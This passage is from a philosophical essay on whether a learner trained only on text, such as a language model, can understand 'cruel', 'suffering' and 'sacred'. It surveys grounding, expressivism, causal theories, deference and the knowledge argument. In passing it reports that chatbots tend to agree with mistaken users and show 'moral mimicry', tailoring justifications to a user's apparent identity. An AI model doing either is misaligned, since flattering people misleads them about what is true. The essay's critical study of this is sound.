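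The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, so it replies, "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help.

The argument rests on a definition. Bender and Koller treat meaning as a relation $M$ between expressions and communicative intents, which are the things people use expressions to get across:

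$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of intents. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, concerns an actual window. Text contains expressions but not intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text could teach anyone which intent goes with which expression. They compare this to training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without showing it what any program does, and then asking it to run one.

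Bender and Koller also sent the message about the bear to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, evidently by a better method than memorising infinitely many replies, which Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have to do. But if meaning requires a link to something outside language, a model could give excellent advice without meaning anything by it. The argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text, and Bender and Koller accept that a learner could acquire some meaning from additional evidence, such as photographs or records of whether a message achieved its purpose.

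### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and what it picks out. "Justice" and "wit" are meaningful, but nobody can point to what they refer to. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend much on the stamps people have seen. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass or larger than a house, and people would recognise them because they know that people buy stamps and attach them to letters to have the letters delivered.

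According to conceptual role theories, a word's meaning comes mainly from how its concept relates to other concepts. Text contains evidence about these relations because people's concepts produced the text, just as the moon's movements contain evidence about gravity.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference and valence as optional parts of a concept's role, which matter for some words and not for others. They don't claim that models have exactly the same concepts as people. Bender and Koller's octopus doesn't know what coconuts look like, but it could know that they grow on trees and that people eat them. "Cruel" is a harder case, because a learner that had everything except the badness would lack most of the concept. The theory doesn't settle whether knowing that people regard cruelty as bad is enough to provide that missing part.

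In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Connecting internal states to the world

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that relations between concepts are not enough for most words, because indefinitely many networks of concepts could be equally coherent. Something else has to determine which network fits the actual world. Turney and Littman's program had a small version of this problem, since it would have run just as smoothly with the good and bad seed words swapped.

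Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two conditions for an internal state to represent something. First, the state must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, learning or natural selection must have favoured the state because it carries that information. This gives the state a function that it can fail to perform. For example, if a brain cell with the function of detecting edges fires when there is no edge, that is a mistake. Smoke without fire isn't a mistake, because smoke doesn't have the function of indicating fire.

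A model can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them or written about it, and a model can be connected to it through people in the same way. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on human feedback. If raters reward accurate answers, training favours internal states that help the model get the facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière have since acknowledged, in a post on the Brains Blog, that models, unlike people, depend completely on human intermediaries, and that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that the problem remains unsolved.

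Their solution is less convincing for moral words. Raters who reward a model for saying that uranium is radioactive can check the answer against physics, but they check the claim that a prank was cruel against their own judgment. The state that training favours might therefore carry information about cruelty or about what raters disapprove of. These differ only where raters are wrong, for example if they have underestimated what a lobster feels.

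### Whether "cruel" is harder than "coconut"

Moral words are easier to learn from text than "coconut" in one respect, because people can often judge a moral case from a description. A judge can decide that a will is unfair after reading it and the family's letters. But if the octopus couldn't connect any of the words to things, no description of a coconut would enable it to find one on a beach.

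But most moral situations don't come with a description. Someone has to notice that a child has gone quiet because she is frightened before anyone can ask whether the teasing was cruel. A text-only learner may depend on somebody else to notice the morally important facts and write them down, much like Danziger's patients, who had more trouble with filmed falls than with written accounts.

Moral words also seem to require more of a learner than a word like "coconut", which a person can understand fully while being indifferent to coconuts. Theories of moral meaning differ most on whether someone can know what "cruel" means and be indifferent to cruelty.

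### Expressivism

According to motivational internalists, someone can't sincerely call hunting for sport wrong without being at least somewhat motivated against it, though she can sincerely call it expensive without caring whether anyone hunts. *Expression and Meaning* uses this example to illustrate the view. Expressivists explain this link to motivation by saying that the function of moral language is to express desire-like attitudes (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015).

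A. J. Ayer argued in 1936 that if I tell someone he acted wrongly in stealing money, I state only that he stole it. By adding that he acted wrongly, I show my disapproval, as I might by saying "You stole that money" in a tone of horror. Charles Stevenson added that people use moral words to change one another's attitudes. According to Allan Gibbard, someone who calls an act wrong expresses her acceptance of norms, including norms about when to feel guilt and anger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* stresses that speakers express these attitudes without asserting that they have them, so "Stealing is wrong" does not describe the speaker the way "I disapprove of stealing" does.

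If expressivism is correct, a learner with no attitudes can't make sincere moral judgments. It can only report how others use the words, though it could do this extremely well. When it says "wrong", it means "what people call wrong". It could also reason with moral words, because it can accept that if lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong too, without disapproving of either. Expressivists have trouble explaining such sentences, a difficulty philosophers associate with Peter Geach.

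The learner's sentences could still have their ordinary meaning. When a clerk types "We are sorry for your loss", the words express sorrow in English even if the clerk feels none. An expressivist can therefore accept that "That was cruel" has its usual meaning when a model writes it, but deny that the model has condemned anything.

Whether a language model has attitudes depends on what an attitude is. If Ayer's disapproval is a feeling, we have no good evidence that any model has it. Gibbard's acceptance of a norm is closer to a disposition to act on the norm and to defend it in discussion. In the steering experiments, changing a model's evaluative representations changed its choices, which is some evidence of a disposition to act on norms.

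Consistency is a bigger problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and lack a stable standpoint. Yu and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, mention "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its justifications to the user's apparent identity. People do this too, but if someone condemned whatever her listener condemned, we would doubt that she disapproved of anything.

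Expressivists may also exaggerate how closely moral speech depends on attitudes. It is absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it." *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox* argues that if moral claims expressed attitudes in the way that assertions express beliefs, "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" would be equally absurd, but it isn't. In experiments, people find sentences like the second odd, though less odd than those like the first. The connection between moral speech and attitudes is probably real but looser than expressivists have claimed, so a speaker could use moral terms competently without caring about morality.

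### Inference and decision

Piantadosi and Hill's theory covers words in general. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood developed a conceptual-role theory for moral terms, in which their meaning comes from their role in practical reasoning. In a simplified example, someone who accepts that it would be wrong to read her sister's diary can infer that anyone who reads it needs an excuse. If she is rational, she also decides not to read it. On this theory, a learner that made the right inferences and decisions would understand "wrong" without also needing to feel disapproval.

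The link between moral concepts and decisions helps with the problem of swapped poles, in which a learner has all the relations between moral words right but nothing marks which end of the scale is good. If the learner consistently chooses the options it places at one end, that end plays the role of "good". Text describes many people making such choices, but a model that only predicts text chooses only words. A model that books travel or answers a company's email also chooses what to do, so it is a better candidate for a learner whose choices mark one end as good.

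Inferentialism is the view that a sentence's meaning lies in what it follows from and what follows from it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inferentialists need some links from perception to words and from words to motivated action.

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) adopts a stricter requirement from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Asserting something commits the speaker to it, so others can demand reasons and hold the speaker responsible if there are none. If a model wrongly calls a remark cruel, only people assess the mistake and bear its consequences. Fenoglio thinks this depends on the model's position in a practice, so improving its abilities could not change it.

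This objection applies to language models but not to learning from text. A robot with eyes, hands and a lifetime of experience would fail the same test if nobody held it responsible for its claims. A hermit who had learned "cruel" from novels could pass once he joined a village and began to argue with his neighbours. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could hold artificial systems responsible in this way.

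### Causal theories and Moral Twin Earth

Some theories of reference require neither attitudes nor accurate beliefs. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains that, on Saul Kripke's account, a speaker can refer to zebras even if she can't describe one correctly, because her use of "zebra" belongs to a chain of communication that began with zebras.

Richard Boyd extended this approach to moral words in the 1980s. He thought "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates its use, roughly the one that tends, over time, to lead people to call things that have it "good". For Boyd, this property was a cluster of things that satisfy human needs and support one another, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life.

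A text-only learner could meet Boyd's requirement indirectly. If what meets human needs shapes how people use "good", it also shapes the text they write and, through that text, how a model uses the word. The model would be weakest at correcting mistakes. People who find that a practice they had praised is making them miserable can stop calling it good, but a model trained on older texts will keep calling it good until it is retrained on texts that report the discovery.

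Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons challenged Boyd's theory with a thought experiment adapted from Hilary Putnam. Putnam had imagined Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. When people there say "water", they refer to that liquid, so they don't disagree with people on Earth who say that water is H₂O.

In Horgan and Timmons's thought experiment, people on Moral Twin Earth use "right" and "wrong" as people on Earth do, to decide how to act and to praise and blame one another. But the words track different properties on the two planets. Suppose that on Earth "right" tracks what has the best consequences. People on Moral Twin Earth feel guilt more readily and sympathy less readily, and their word tracks obedience to certain duties. A visitor from Earth says it would be right to break a promise to spare several strangers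 some pain, and her host says it would be wrong.

The visitor and her host seem to disagree, but if Boyd is correct, they are talking about different properties and could both be speaking truly. Horgan and Timmons concluded that causal regulation doesn't determine what moral words mean. Many philosophers think the two seem to disagree because their moral words play the same role in guiding action.

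A text-only model trained on the writings of Earth and another trained on those of Moral Twin Earth will give opposite verdicts on the promise. On Boyd's theory, each model's moral words refer to what its own community's words refer to, so each may be right. On a conceptual-role theory, the models themselves disagree only if moral words guide their own decisions. Otherwise they only repeat a disagreement between the two planets. A third model, trained on both sets of writings with no indication of their origin, would be a problem for Boyd's theory, because two different properties would regulate its use of one word. Real models are somewhat like the third, since their training texts come from communities with different moralities.

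The Moral Twin Earth thought experiment isn't decisive. Janice Dowell argues that intuitions about what words mean in an imaginary language are poor evidence, because competence in one's own language gives no special insight into another. A visitor to Twin Earth and her host might also disagree about what to do even if they mean different things by "right".

### Borrowing a meaning from the community

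Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that people can think with concepts they only partly understand. In his best-known example, a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts the correction. Burge thinks the man had a false belief about arthritis, rather than a true belief about a condition that only he calls "arthritis". When the man uses the word, it means what it means in his community because he relies on others to set the standard for its use.

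By the same reasoning, a person who has never thought hard about cruelty and wrongly assumes that only deliberate acts can be cruel can still have beliefs about cruelty. A text-only learner with gaps in its understanding could then use moral words with their full meaning if it can defer to people who understand them better.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models may be able to refer to things because their words have a history of use in a human community. People refer to the Andromeda galaxy in the same way, without having had any contact with it.

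*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention to defer. In Kripke's example, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. His use of the name traces back causally to the emperor, but he isn't talking about the emperor. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Putnam also required certain intentions, such as the intention to refer to the same stuff as other speakers. The paper calls for experiments on whether models can meet these conditions.

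One possible experiment would test whether a model defers to the community about what a word means. Chatbots often accept corrections, but they also tend to agree with users who are mistaken, so accepting a correction would not be enough. A model that gave up a mistaken use of "arthritis" when corrected, but kept the proper meaning when a user confidently misdefined the word, would be deferring to the community rather than to whoever spoke last.

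Deference also helps less with moral words than with medical ones. The man with arthritis can defer to his doctor about both what "arthritis" means and whether he has it. No one has comparable authority on what is unjust. Someone in a slave-owning society who called slavery unjust when everyone around her denied it was not misusing the word, even though she had learned it from them and had to rely on her own judgment to apply it.

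### Morality as a social construction

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that language models already grasp morality before developers train them to behave well. They start with a broad theory of meaning, in which one experience is a sign of another. A loud noise signifies danger to an animal, and a name signifies a person. The concept of a thing consists of everything it signifies and everything that signifies it. The concept of fairness, for example, consists partly of impartiality and deserved rewards, because people connect them with fairness.

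Pock and colleagues treat values as social objects, which exist only because societies develop and continually revise them. A child learns "fairness" from the norms around her, and when she shouts "That's unfair!" she slightly changes what other people will learn. Pock and colleagues think all text taken together represents this system well. Training adjusts a language model's internal connections to fit the text, so the model becomes a miniature of the society that wrote it. They conclude that such models grasp morality "in concept", and that further training on human feedback narrows this grasp to the values of whoever supplies the feedback.

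The claim is weaker than it sounds. Pock and colleagues concede on a conference poster that models may not grasp the "content" of morality. Their example is a model that can be prompted to answer a question about gay marriage as a religious fundamentalist, a libertarian or a hedonist would. A good historian of ethics has similar knowledge. She can explain why each party condemned the others without necessarily holding a view herself.

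Their theory also makes it hard for a model to be morally mistaken. Pock and colleagues imagine a model that describes helping a friend spread fake news as acceptable. They suggest that, before calling this an error, we might read it as evidence of a moral system that exists in society. They allow that a model can misrepresent society, for instance because oral cultures leave few texts, but that is a mistake about what people think. Someone who believes that slavery was unjust even where everybody accepted it must also allow that a whole society can be morally mistaken.

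The poster compares training on human feedback to the treatment in *A Clockwork Orange*, where doctors drug Alex so that he feels sick while watching violent films. Afterwards violence disgusts him, but he seems no more moral than before. The comparison is a fair warning that aversion isn't understanding, but it also counts against the models that Pock and colleagues prefer, which lack such training and so have the moral discourse but may have no aversion at all.

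Their argument works best for concepts that social practice creates. A promise exists because people treat certain words as binding, so a learner that knew all about the practice would know most of what there is to know about promises. The argument works less well for something like an injured dog's pain, which doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it.

The table shows what each account implies about a text-only learner. Several accounts concern only what a word means or refers to, so a learner could meet their requirements without appreciating anything.

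| Account | Association | Application | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicative intent (Bender and Koller) | Learnable from text | Fails when the learner has to connect words to things | Not addressed, but unlikely without access to what speakers intend |
| Conceptual role (Piantadosi and Hill) | Learnable, and part of the meaning | Possible for described cases | Depends on whether knowing that people regard something as bad is enough |
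| Conceptual role with a link to decision (Wedgwood) | Learnable but insufficient | Requires the right inferences | Partial, if moral judgments guide the learner's decisions |
| Information favoured by training (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Learnable but insufficient | Possible, though the learner may track raters' approval instead | Not required |
| Expressivism (Ayer, Stevenson, Gibbard) | Learnable | Can predict other people's verdicts | Requires attitudes of the learner's own |
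| Causal regulation (Boyd) | Learnable, but reference doesn't depend on it | Roughly as good as the community's, but slow to correct | Not required |
| Deference (Burge) | Partial knowledge is enough | May be poor | Not required |
| Social construction (Pock and colleagues) | Learnable, and most of what they mean by grasping morality | Accurate if it matches what some part of society thinks | Not claimed |

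## Suffering: whether its badness can be known without feeling it

A text-only learner could use the word "suffering" with its ordinary meaning and still not know something important about suffering. People often suspect this of a friend who has never had a migraine but claims to know how awful they are. The best-known argument for that suspicion was originally about colour.

### The knowledge argument

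In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical. That would refute physicalism, the view that all facts are physical.

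In *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, Mørch retells the story with pain. Her Mary has never felt any, either because she has led a perfectly safe and healthy life or because she was born insensitive to pain and has just cured herself. She already knows everything about the physiology of pain when she burns her hand and feels it for the first time.

An argument against learning from text needs a weaker conclusion than Jackson's. Even if every fact is physical, a text-only learner would lack any fact that words cannot convey to someone without the experience. Howell (2007) directs the knowledge argument against objective description in general, and thinks it also refutes dualism insofar as dualists claim to describe the mind objectively. He rejects the defence of objective description that Mary's new information is merely impossible to express. That defence would not help a text-only learner anyway,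 because no book contains information that nobody can express.

### Kahane's normative version

Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, asks whether a person's first pain also teaches her something about reasons and value. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Someone who has never felt pain feels it for the first time.
2. She gains normative knowledge that she didn't have before. As Mørch summarises it, she learns why pain is bad and why people shouldn't inflict it on others.
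3. Internalism about practical reason can't explain this gain.
4. Internalism is therefore mistaken.

Internalism about practical reason is the view that a person's reasons for acting depend on her own desires and other motivations. (It is not the motivational internalism that expressivists try to explain.)

Most of the dispute is likely to concern the third step. One natural defense is that Mary could have known all about her motivations before the burn. A psychologist could have told her that she would desperately want the pain to stop. If her reason to avoid pain consisted only of that desire, she would already have known about the reason, and the burn would have taught her nothing about reasons.

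An internalist can answer that the burn gave Mary a new desire and therefore a new reason, which she notices. That explains why she now has a reason to hold her hand under the tap. It explains less well why she might be ashamed of having told a burned colleague last year to stop making a fuss, since she seems to have discovered that the colleague's pain already mattered then.

Kahane's argument counts against text-only learning only with two further assumptions. The first is that Mary had read everything relevant before the burn, including physiology as well as memoirs and poems by people in terrible pain. The second is that no further reading could have taught her what she learned from the burn. But the new argument does not need the third step. If people learn something about value from a burn that they could not learn from any book, text leaves something out whether or not internalism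 is true.

The strength of the argument then depends on whether Mary learns that pain is bad, why it is bad, or how bad it is.

### That pain is bad

Mary can know that pain is bad in the way most people know that smoking causes cancer, by hearing it from people who are in a position to know. Lee, in *Metaethical Experientialism*, reads Kahane as arguing that anyone who doesn't know how pain feels is not in a position to know that it is bad. That seems too strong. A doctor born insensitive to pain, who gives her patients morphine because she has learned from them that agony is terrible, surely knows that their agony is bad.

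The claim is more plausible if it is about working out that pain is bad without being told. Lee thinks that someone with a purely functional concept of pain, such as "the state that injuries cause and that makes people cry out and pull away", arguably couldn't use that concept to work out, just by thinking, that pain is bad.

Lee thinks that anyone who knows what extreme pain is like can thereby know that it is bad. He invites doubters to press a hand against a hot skillet and then ask themselves whether the experience is bad. His view is controversial because he thinks the badness of pain follows from how it feels, and many philosophers believe that no ethical conclusion follows from purely descriptive premises. But even if he is right, a person can also learn that pain is bad without feeling it, just as someone indoors can learn that it is raining from a person who has just come in.

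Learning that pain is bad by feeling it can go wrong in a different way from learning it through text. Lee describes a "hedonic invert", whose burns hurt as much as anyone's but who concludes from how they feel that they are good. This person seems much more confused than someone with other strange values. A text-only learner who had read only books that praised pain would also conclude that it is good, but he would merely be misinformed.

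### Why pain is bad

Before the burn, Mary can say that pain is bad because it hurts. If someone asks why hurting is bad, she can add that people hate it, that it keeps them awake and that they will do almost anything to stop it. Each answer is true, but someone could still ask "why" after each one.

Mørch thinks experience brings these questions to an end. Her question is slightly different from Kahane's: she wants to explain why people do avoid pain, not why they should. After the burn, Mary can think that people avoid pain because it feels like *this*, and she has no urge to ask why something that feels like this would make people avoid it. Explanations in physics never reach such a point. A law of physics can explain a law of chemistry, but eventually physicists have to say that the basic laws simply hold.

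Mørch also imagines Maya, who has never been in pain and doesn't know that people avoid it. When Maya steps on a nail, she can immediately predict from this one experience that she and everyone else will try to avoid the feeling unless they have a reason to put up with it. Someone learning this from observation would need many cases. In another version, Maya holds on to an electric wire because she is determined to study the pain. She never sees herself trying to escape it, but she still knows that she would have let go if she had not been so curious.

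A text-only learner can make Maya's prediction too, from other people's reports. It would lack her sense that the connection between pain and avoidance is obvious, and the dispute is over whether that sense is knowledge.

The sense that pain must cause aversion might only be an innate expectation. Infants seem to expect that objects can't affect one another at a distance, and evolution could have given people a similar expectation about pain. Mørch replies that people can imagine action at a distance if they try, but can't imagine terrible pain making somebody want more of it solely because of how it feels. The difference is real, but it may arise because a person who vividly imagines pain probably feels some aversion while doing so. That could make pain without aversion hard to imagine even if the two were only contingently connected.

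Text does contain the explanation Lee considers correct, that pain is bad because of how it feels. But before the burn, Mary knows this explanation without knowing how pain feels. If text leaves out anything about the badness of pain, it is most likely this feeling.

### How bad pain is

People write a great deal about how bad different pains are. They rate them, rank them and report what they would give up to avoid them. A text-only learner with enough of these reports could rank hundreds of painful conditions correctly and estimate how much worse one is than another.

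Suppose people consider one hour of pain from a kidney stone exactly as bad as three hours of headache. If badness is intensity multiplied by time, a learner with only text might give the kidney stone an intensity of 9 and the headache 3, since 1 × 9 = 3 × 3. But 90 and 30 fit the reports equally well, because people would make the same comparisons if every experience were ten times as intense. The learner would know the ratio between the two pains but not how bad either one is. Someone who has had a headache knows how bad that was, so she can use the ratio to work out how bad the kidney stone would be.

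A sceptic could deny that this further fact exists. In any case, knowing how much worse one pain is than another is enough for choosing between them, so a text-only learner that knew this would give the last dose of morphine to the right patient.

Lee thinks someone who knows what an experience is like is in a position to know at least roughly how good or bad it is. This applies to the kinds of experience that person has had, and other people's may be different. A man who has had one mild migraine may think his colleague is exaggerating hers. Ten thousand reports are probably a better guide than his one migraine to how bad migraines are for people in general.

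### An ability or a new concept

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis denied that Mary learns any new fact. According to their ability hypothesis, she gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine pain. Lewis added the ability to predict one's own behaviour by imagining a situation. For example, someone who knows the taste of Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, can easily tell whether he would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

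Other philosophers, including Brian Loar and David Papineau, accept that Mary gains factual knowledge but think she has only acquired a new concept for a fact she already knew. An example from John Perry shows how a new way of thinking about an old fact can change what someone does. Perry follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper who is making a mess, until he sees the torn sack in his own cart. A security guard could already have known that John Perry was making a mess. Perry's thought "I am making a mess" is about the same event, but only this thought makes him stop and fix the sack.

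Both replies are meant to defend physicalism, and they may succeed. But if feeling pain provides an ability or a concept, a text-only learner that has never felt pain lacks it. By Burge's reasoning, the learner could still think about pain with only a partial understanding of the concept. If either reply is right, the learner might know every fact about pain and its badness despite lacking that ability or concept.

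That may not matter much for appreciation. Grasping why suffering matters could well depend on being able to imagine it, or on thinking of it as "this" rather than as "the state that patients rate at 8".

Mørch finds both replies unconvincing as answers to her own argument. Being able to predict that people will avoid pain is not the same as understanding why they do, and she doubts that a new concept can explain anything unless it presents a fact that explains it. Perry's discovery also changed his behaviour only because he already wanted not to make a mess, whereas she thinks pain can make people avoid it without any prior desire. But she concedes that Kahane's argument may be easier to answer in this way. Perhaps the burn gives Mary the ability to condemn pain, as an expressivist might suggest, and Mary mistakes this for discovering that pain is bad.

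### Badness as dislike

The reply most favourable to text is that pain is bad because the person in pain dislikes it. People often describe what they dislike. If that dislike is all that makes pain bad, a text-only learner can know why pain is bad as well as anyone can.

The usual argument that pain is bad only because people dislike it starts from two claims: people need not dislike the sensation of pain, and when they don't, it isn't bad in itself. Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, argues that someone can accept both claims and still believe that pain, when it is bad, is bad because of how it feels. In the same way, a joke in Hungarian amuses only people who know Hungarian, but their knowledge of the language isn't what makes the joke funny.

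Lee considers three ways that disliking pain could be related to its hurting. If people dislike pain because it hurts, then the hurting ultimately explains the badness. If pain hurts because people dislike it, the badness can still lie in the hurt that the dislike produces. The dislike view is a real alternative only if the two are independent. But it would then imply that if a man felt exactly what a torture victim feels and didn't dislike it, nothing bad would be happening to him. Lee can hardly imagine such a case, and he finds it very hard to believe that the man's experience would not be bad.

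The dislike view also helps a text-only learner less than it seems to. People dislike both coriander and being burned, and a learner has to know why being burned matters so much more. It could learn that people try much harder to avoid burns. But if it had never disliked anything, it would have learned "dislike" from text as well, and the same question would arise about dislike as about pain.

### Pain without distress

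Some people report pain that they don't mind. Goldstick (2023), in *Can a Thought's Whole Subject-Matter Be Itself?*, recounts a 1948 report on ten dying patients given prefrontal lobotomies to relieve pain that nothing else could treat. When questioned afterwards, all ten said they noticed some pain when they thought about it but were indifferent to it. Patients with pain asymbolia, a neurological disorder, also describe pains that don't bother them. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Pain for Ethicists* mentions many published cases of pain without unpleasantness.

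Researchers have disagreed about how to describe such people. The anaesthesiologist Henry Beecher studied American soldiers wounded at Anzio in the Second World War. Many of them said their extensive wounds didn't hurt, or hurt too little for them to want medication, although they complained as loudly as anyone about a clumsily inserted needle. Some theorists thought these men had the sensation of pain, but that joy at surviving blocked their reaction to it. Ronald Melzack and Kenneth Casey considered "nonpainful pain" a paradox and concluded that the soldiers felt no pain. Their conclusion is reasonable for men who said they felt none, but it fits the lobotomy patients less naturally, because those patients said they did feel pain.

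Mørch adopts Nikola Grahek's explanation that ordinary pain combines a sensation with a feeling of unpleasantness. Each can occur alone. People with asymbolia have the sensation without the unpleasantness, and a few other patients have reported an unpleasant feeling that they could not describe further.

If Grahek is right, suffering depends on the unpleasantness of pain, which may be the part that people find hardest to put into words. That would make the badness of suffering harder to learn from text. Much of the vocabulary of pain, such as "burning", "stabbing" and "throbbing", describes the sensation, and the lobotomy patients could presumably have used these words accurately about pains they didn't mind.

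Grahek's explanation also reveals a weakness in the story of Mary. Nausea, grief and loneliness are unpleasant too, so if Mary was ever lonely in her room, she already knew something about unpleasantness, and the burn taught her less than it seems to. People born insensitive to pain can likewise know unpleasantness from other experiences. To represent a learner with only text, Mary would need never to have had an unpleasant experience. Such a person is hard to imagine, so intuitions about what she would learn from a burn deserve less trust than intuitions about the original Mary.

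These patients don't refute the dislike view. Its defenders can say the patients have lost an attitude, while Grahek would say they have lost a feeling. Someone who felt no unpleasantness would presumably not mind the pain either, so both accounts predict the same reports.

### Acquaintance with suffering

Bertrand Russell distinguished knowing truths about a thing from being acquainted with it, which means being directly aware of it. People seem to recognise the difference when they say "I know the pain of losing someone", by which they mean the pain itself and not a fact about it. Some philosophers think that acquaintance is what Mary gains when she leaves the room.

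In *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, Atiq applies this idea to an old puzzle about people who know that others are suffering and don't care. They may be rational and well informed, yet they seem to be missing something, which Atiq argues is acquaintance with the other person's suffering. He defines suffering as conscious pain and a felt aversion to it, and claims that anyone acquainted with someone else's suffering would necessarily be motivated to relieve it.

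Atiq accepts that nobody can be directly acquainted with someone else's suffering. The closest anyone comes is empathic distress, which approximates the other person's suffering because it is also unpleasant. A nurse who feels this distress at a bedside can get rid of it by helping the patient or by thinking about something else. Atiq considers helping a form of intellectual courage, because a person who turns away protects herself from an unwelcome reality, much as a wishful thinker does.

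On this account, a text-only learner with no feelings would be even further from acquaintance with suffering than a callous person is. Human readers can get an approximation of that acquaintance from text, because a novel can distress them.

Atiq's central claim is hard to test. A torturer who was once tortured knows what he is inflicting and does it anyway. Atiq can reply that the torturer is acquainted only with his own past suffering, not his victim's. But nobody is acquainted with another person's suffering, so no actual case can show how full acquaintance would affect someone's motives. The imaginary doctor who has never felt pain is the opposite case, and she also gives reason to doubt the claim. If she gets up at three in the morning because her patient is in agony, she is treating his suffering as a reason to act, though perhaps without fully understanding it.

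### Wittgenstein on the word "pain"

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that sensation words don't get their meaning from private samples. If he is right, the fact that Mary had never had a sample of pain doesn't by itself show that she didn't know what "pain" meant. *New Criteria for Pain* (Cashell, 2011) reconstructs the argument from remarks in the *Philosophical Investigations*.

Suppose a man concentrates on a feeling and calls it "S". The next day he has a feeling that seems the same and calls it "S" again. He may have misremembered the first one, but he has nothing to check his impression against. Whatever seems right to him will count as right, so Wittgenstein concludes that there is no such thing as being right here. A word needs a standard that doesn't depend on one person's impression. The word "pain" has public standards in what people do and say, including how someone behaves after an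 injury and how others respond.

People talk about one another's pain every day without difficulty. This would be hard to explain if each person knew pain only from her own case, since nobody could then tell whether anyone else had the same thing.

If Wittgenstein is right, lacking a private sample of pain doesn't prevent a text-only learner from meaning pain by "pain". Mary could have understood the word before she burned her hand, and her surprise at the burn would not show that she had misunderstood it.

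But the public use of "pain" includes more than sentences. Cashell stresses that it rests on behaviour that comes before language. When a child screams, adults go to her without first reasoning that people who scream are usually in pain and so she probably is too. Talk about pain extends this instinctive concern. A text-only learner can read about such responses, but it can only infer that the child is in pain. It also can't say "It hurts!" in place of crying out, as people do. It could learn much of the practice from descriptions without being able to take part in all of it.

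The rules for using "pain" also don't determine what is bad about it. Goldstick points out that a language could have a rule against calling a sensation "pain" if it isn't at all unpleasant. Under that rule, the lobotomy patients who said they noticed some pain would have been misusing the word, but the rule would make no difference to whether they were suffering.

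## Sacred: whether an outsider can master the concept

Someone who doesn't understand why a grove is sacred may have felt everything a believer has felt, including awe, fear and gratitude. If she lacks something, it is probably a way of life in which people treat groves as sacred, and a commitment to treating them that way herself. A text-only learner has not taken part in that way of life either. But people can describe practices more easily than sensations, so "sacred" might be easier to learn from text than "suffering".

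### Things that people set apart

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim gave the best-known account of the sacred in *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912). He defined sacred things as those a community sets apart and protects with prohibitions, and profane things as everything that must be kept away from them.

Durkheim thought that almost anything could be sacred, including a rock, a tree or a piece of wood, because sacredness comes from the community, not the object. Among the Arrernte of central Australia, the uninitiated could not touch or even see certain pieces of wood and stone called churinga. Durkheim pointed out that only an engraved mark distinguished these from ordinary wood and stone. He also described people's respect for sacred objects, the thought of which makes them do some things and refrain from others without calculating whether this will help or harm them.

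His definition seems to make the concept easy to learn. A sociologist with no religion can look for things that people fence off, refuse to touch and speak quietly around. She would have to leave out some cases, such as nuclear waste, which is fenced off to protect people rather than the waste. But with a little care she could list everything that a community treats as sacred.

The list would help the sociologist less with new cases. Suppose a fire destroys a church's relic, and a museum offers the church an exact copy printed from a scan. No prohibition protects the copy yet, so Durkheim's definition doesn't settle whether it is sacred. To predict the congregation's opinions, she needs to know more than what people have prohibited so far.

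### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that nobody could make such predictions without seeing the point of the insiders' evaluations. He was arguing against non-cognitivists, including expressivists, who might divide "sacred" into a neutral description and an attitude of reverence towards whatever fits it. According to Blomberg, McDowell thought non-cognitivists had to divide thick concepts this way if they wanted to treat moral discussion as rational.

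Applied to "sacred", the argument as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it has these steps:

1. If "sacred" divides into a neutral description and an evaluation, someone could learn exactly which things insiders call sacred without understanding the evaluation.
2. Nobody could learn this without understanding the evaluation, because learning it includes applying the word correctly to new cases and noticing one's own mistakes.
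3. Therefore "sacred" does not divide in this way.

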